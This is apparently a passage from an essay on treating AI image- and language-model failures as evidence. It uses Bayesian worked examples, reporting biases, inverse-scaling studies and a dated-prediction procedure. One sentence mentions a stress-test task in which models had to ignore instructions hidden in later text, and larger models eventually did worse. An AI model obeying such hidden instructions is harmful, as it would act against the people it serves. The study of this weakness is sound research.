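Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose that a forecaster in June 2022 gives a probability p to the hypothesis that reliable colour binding is out of reach of present techniques. If a test result has probability a under that hypothesis and probability b otherwise, the forecaster's new probability should be

p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

The numbers here are invented, with p set at 20%. If binding is out of reach, a generator built on CLIP will almost certainly fail, so a might be 0.99. But CLIP's training gave it little reason to learn binding, so such a generator would probably fail in any case, and b might be 0.90. The failure then changes the estimate to

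0.20 · 0.99 / (0.20 · 0.99 + 0.80 · 0.90) ≈ 0.22

The forecaster has seen what looks like a striking failure and has moved by two percentage points.

Now suppose that developers remove the suspected cause, for example by replacing the encoder, and test the new generator. If binding is out of reach, it should still fail, with a probability of perhaps 0.90. If the old encoder was the problem, failure should be much less likely, perhaps 0.20. A failure in this test moves the forecaster from 20% to 53%:

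0.20 · 0.90 / (0.20 · 0.90 + 0.80 · 0.20) ≈ 0.53

A success has the remaining probabilities, 0.10 and 0.80, and moves the forecaster down to 3%:

0.20 · 0.10 / (0.20 · 0.10 + 0.80 · 0.80) ≈ 0.03

If binding were out of reach, a reliable success would, strictly speaking, be impossible, but the 0.10 allows for luck, lenient judges and prompts that had leaked into the training data.

People who start from different views move by different amounts, but the same test is informative for all of them.

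| Probability of a limit beforehand | After a CLIP-based generator fails | After failure persists with the cause removed | After success with the cause removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 22% | 53% | 3% |
| 60% | 62% | 87% | 16% |

More examples of the original failure add little evidence. Each one multiplies the odds of a limit by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten independent examples would raise the probability of a limit from 20% to 39%, but these examples aren't independent. Once one CLIP-based generator has failed, the next is likely to fail for the same reason, whether or not a limit exists.

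The jump to 53% also depends on the diagnosis being right. If the forecaster suspects that the drawing network is partly to blame, a generator with a new encoder might well fail even though binding is within reach. With b at 0.60 instead of 0.20, the same failure moves the estimate only to 27%. This was roughly the situation with the experiments on CLIP and hard negatives, which removed only some of CLIP's binding errors but left other fixable causes to try.

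### Timing and reliability

The commenter was nearly right that the red stop signs are no evidence about the limits of future AI systems. But most people who make forecasts about AI also want to know when a system will be able to do something and how often it will fail.

Consider someone who had been impressed by the pictures that OpenAI chose for DALL-E 2's launch. Before trying the stop-sign prompt, this person thinks there is a 30% chance that the best available generator can already handle such prompts, a 40% chance that one will within three years, a 25% chance that it will take longer and a 5% chance that present techniques can never do it. The generator then fails. The first possibility is gone, and the other three have to share its 30% in proportion:

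| When generators can do it | Before the test | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Already | 30% | 0% |
| Within three years | 40% | 57% |
| Later | 25% | 36% |
| Never with present techniques | 5% | 7% |

This person's estimated chance of waiting more than three years, or forever, has risen from 30% to 43%, but they still have almost no doubt about the ceiling. The crowd that gave Alexander a 90% chance of winning by the end of 2023 made this kind of timing mistake, since he won in 2025.

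The failure is even more informative about reliability. If at most two of Kirk and Krueger's ten signs were green, DALL-E 2's true success rate on that prompt was very probably below 56%, because a generator with a higher rate would produce so few green signs in fewer than one in 40 sets of ten.

A generator can also produce some correct pictures years before it does so reliably. If it fails 80% of the time and each year's model halves the error rate, it takes seven years to get below 1%. During nearly all of that time, optimists and critics could both find real examples to support their views.

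### Which failures people remember

A forecaster could skip the analysis of causes and ask how often people have fixed similar errors. The retested errors described earlier suggest that people often do. But nobody has kept a complete record, and the known errors are not a representative sample.

Critics publicise failures that are funny and can be described in one sentence, such as an image generator's failure to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Such errors are easy to retest and fix. A tendency to get one detail in 30 wrong has no famous example, so hardly anyone reports that it persists. Developers may also work on the errors that embarrass them most, in which case the famous ones disappear sooner than similar ones that nobody wrote about.

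People also choose which retests to report. Suppose critics publish 100 failures and later models fix 60 of them. If enthusiasts write about 80% of the fixed failures and 30% of the others, readers will hear of 48 fixes and 12 lasting failures, so the fix rate will look like 80% instead of 60%.

Bowman described a bias in the other direction. Developers repeat their successes with every new model, but few people recheck old failures, so reports of them stay in the literature after they have stopped being true. In 2017, two researchers showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage fooled the best programs of the time for answering questions about it. On one version of their test, the best of those programs scored 39 out of 100, and by 2019 a newer one scored 69. Researchers still kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

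Careful studies of failures also take time. Bowman randomly sampled ten analyses of language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model with nearly the same design scored 96%. Someone who read widely in 2021 would have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

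Some tests are biased because researchers build them entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model then scores 0%, and similar models do badly, so the scores don't measure how capable the models are. Bowman pointed out that researchers could also build a test on which a careful person would score 0%, because people often disagree about the right answer.

To avoid these distortions, Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist and whether someone designed the test to trick it. Someone reporting the stop sign failure would say that the generator depended on CLIP, that Google had recently announced a rival that seemed better at binding, and that the prompt set an unusual colour against a very common one. One sentence with these details would have prevented some of the argument. Bowman worried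 that people who underrate AI will be unprepared for its dangers. He also thought that hype was harmful, and he wasn't trying to defend AI companies.

To get a fair base rate, someone would have to retest a random sample from a large set of old prompts, including those the old model got right. They could then compare famous failures with unpublished ones of the same kind and age. If both had improved equally, deliberate patching would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

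Optimists often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by finding a new failure whenever a model fixes an old one. Finding new failures is fair if the question is whether today's model is generally intelligent, because nobody has an exact list of what general intelligence requires, and any important human ability that the model lacks counts against the claim. But a list of failures that changes with every model is poor evidence that future models will hit a limit. To argue for a limit, critics need a kind of problem that they can define in advance and that stays hard.

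### Errors that grow with size

An error that got worse as models grew would be much better evidence against scaling than one that merely persisted. In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for finding such errors in language models. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, according to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). They tested models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations, including private models that entrants couldn't have tuned their tasks to. People found the tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

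Four of the 11 tasks closely resemble the red stop sign, because the prompt conflicts with something the model learned in training. They show prior override in text, and scaling made it worse. In one task, the model has to copy a sentence with a typo, "prios" instead of "priors". Small models usually copied the typo, while larger ones more often corrected it. In another, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and the model has to use the new value. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that larger models rely more on the usual patterns because they have learned them more thoroughly.

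The trend didn't last in most cases. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same tasks to PaLM, a Google language model with up to 540 billion parameters. It was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

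Wei and colleagues guessed that each task contains an easier task that distracts the model. A small model can do neither and guesses. A medium-sized one does the wrong task well, and a large one notices what the prompt really asks for. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that a model falls back on guessing unless it can do the easy task, which it can with probability d, and that it then resists the distraction with probability r. It will be right with probability

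(1 − d)/2 + d·r

This is 50% when d = 0, 18% when d = 0.8 and r = 0.1, and 90% when d = 1 and r = 0.9. A forecaster who saw only the first two models would have predicted that a larger model would do even worse.

Changing the prompt also helped. When Wei and colleagues included one worked example, performance no longer fell steadily as models grew on any of the four remaining tasks. Asking the model to reason step by step helped further on most tasks. But they warned that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a model has solved the task. The largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest at copying sentences that contained errors.

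An improving trend can also reverse. In one of the prize tasks, a model had to ignore instructions hidden in later text, and larger models improved before they got worse. McKenzie and colleagues found it particularly hard to predict what would happen when a prompt conflicts with a strong prior from training. A larger model might learn when to trust the prompt, or it might rely more heavily on the prior. GPT-4 was still poor at one such task, in which it had to give a famous saying a new ending.

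Newer research has found other errors that grow with model size. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 test questions on which larger open models did worse than smaller ones. These made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the questions in each test. In any big collection, larger models will do worse on some questions by chance, though here the pattern appeared in four families of models. If limiting the length of answers reverses the ranking, as the title claims, the larger models had the ability but did worse because their answers were long, which would be another case of competence without performance.

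*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested whether more reasoning before answering could make models perform worse. It rarely did on tasks from the 2022 contest, but it did on some new tasks written to provoke the problem. So an error that grows with model size doesn't necessarily grow with reasoning, or vice versa.

A rising error rate for the stop sign would have been a good reason to doubt that increasing model size alone would help soon, but even that would not have shown a lasting limit.

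### Forecasts that name an ability

Optimists have a weakness of their own, which two philosophers describe in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024). They distinguish a weak claim about scaling from a strong one. The weak claim is that a model's average error on new data falls with the computing power x that developers use to train it, according to

error = a·xᵏ

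where k is a negative number, between about −0.07 and −0.35 in early measurements. Ten times the computing power would then cut the error by between 15% and 55%. Researchers can easily test this, because the error either follows the curve or doesn't. But hardly anyone would care about the curve if it had no connection with what models can do. It doesn't say at what point a generator will draw a stop sign green.

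The strong claim is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute it, because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when. If a model lacks an ability, a supporter can say that a bigger model will have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also cite evidence that some sudden leaps come from scores that give no credit until the whole answer is right. This kind of scoring is also why Okawa and colleagues' model seemed to learn its last shape all at once.

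In the earlier calculation, such a supporter would give every failure a probability close to 1 whether or not a limit exists. The ratio of a to b is then also close to 1, so no failure can change their mind. They should get little credit for successes either, because someone who predicts that one of 20 abilities will appear, without saying which, has given each only about a 5% chance. The earlier test could move the forecaster to 53% because, under the optimistic hypothesis, the expected failure rate was only 20%.

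The complaint isn't fair to every optimist, since Alexander named five prompts and a date and could have lost. It also applies to critics who expect every future model to fail at something. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions before running a test and use several kinds of score. They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines, so even a precise prediction might be about the wrong ability.

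### A procedure for the next failure

The steps below are one way to work out what a newly found error implies. The example is GPT-4o's tendency to draw clocks showing ten past ten.

1. Name the suspected cause, and say what would be different if it were something else. If the cause is the many advertisements that show this time, the generator should do well when a user asks for 10:10 and badly when a user asks for 4:50. If it can't place pointers at all, it should also fail with compasses and speedometers.

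2. Vary that cause and keep everything else the same. A developer could fine-tune the generator on computer-drawn clocks that show all times equally often. An outsider could let a language model draw the clock by writing a program. If the first change works, the training pictures were probably to blame. If only the second works, present techniques can still draw the clock, but image networks may have a more stubborn problem.

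3. Use prompts that nobody has published. A dial can show 720 different times to the minute, so a tester can pick 200 at random and keep the list secret. If a generator gets all 200 right, its true error rate on such prompts is probably below 1.5%.

4. Plot the error rate against size, with a separate line for each method. A falling line supports those who trust in scaling, while a flat line that drops when the method changes supports those who blame the method. The line may also level off. Error rates of 40%, 25% and 17.5%, each at ten times the previous size, are heading for about 10% and not zero, because each improvement is half the one before. Three points are too few to be sure of this, and the language-model contest showed that such lines can turn around. Companies rarely publish the size of their best generators, so for these a tester may have to use release dates instead.

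5. State a dated prediction, with a pass mark and a rule for choosing the system. For example, by 31 December 2027 the best generator available to the public, working without code, will show the right time on at least 190 of the 200 clocks, according to three judges who don't know which program drew them. Each side then gives its probability. If a critic says 10% and an optimist says 80%, the result will be strong evidence for one of them. If they give nearly the same figure, the test can't settle their disagreement, and they need to find a different one.
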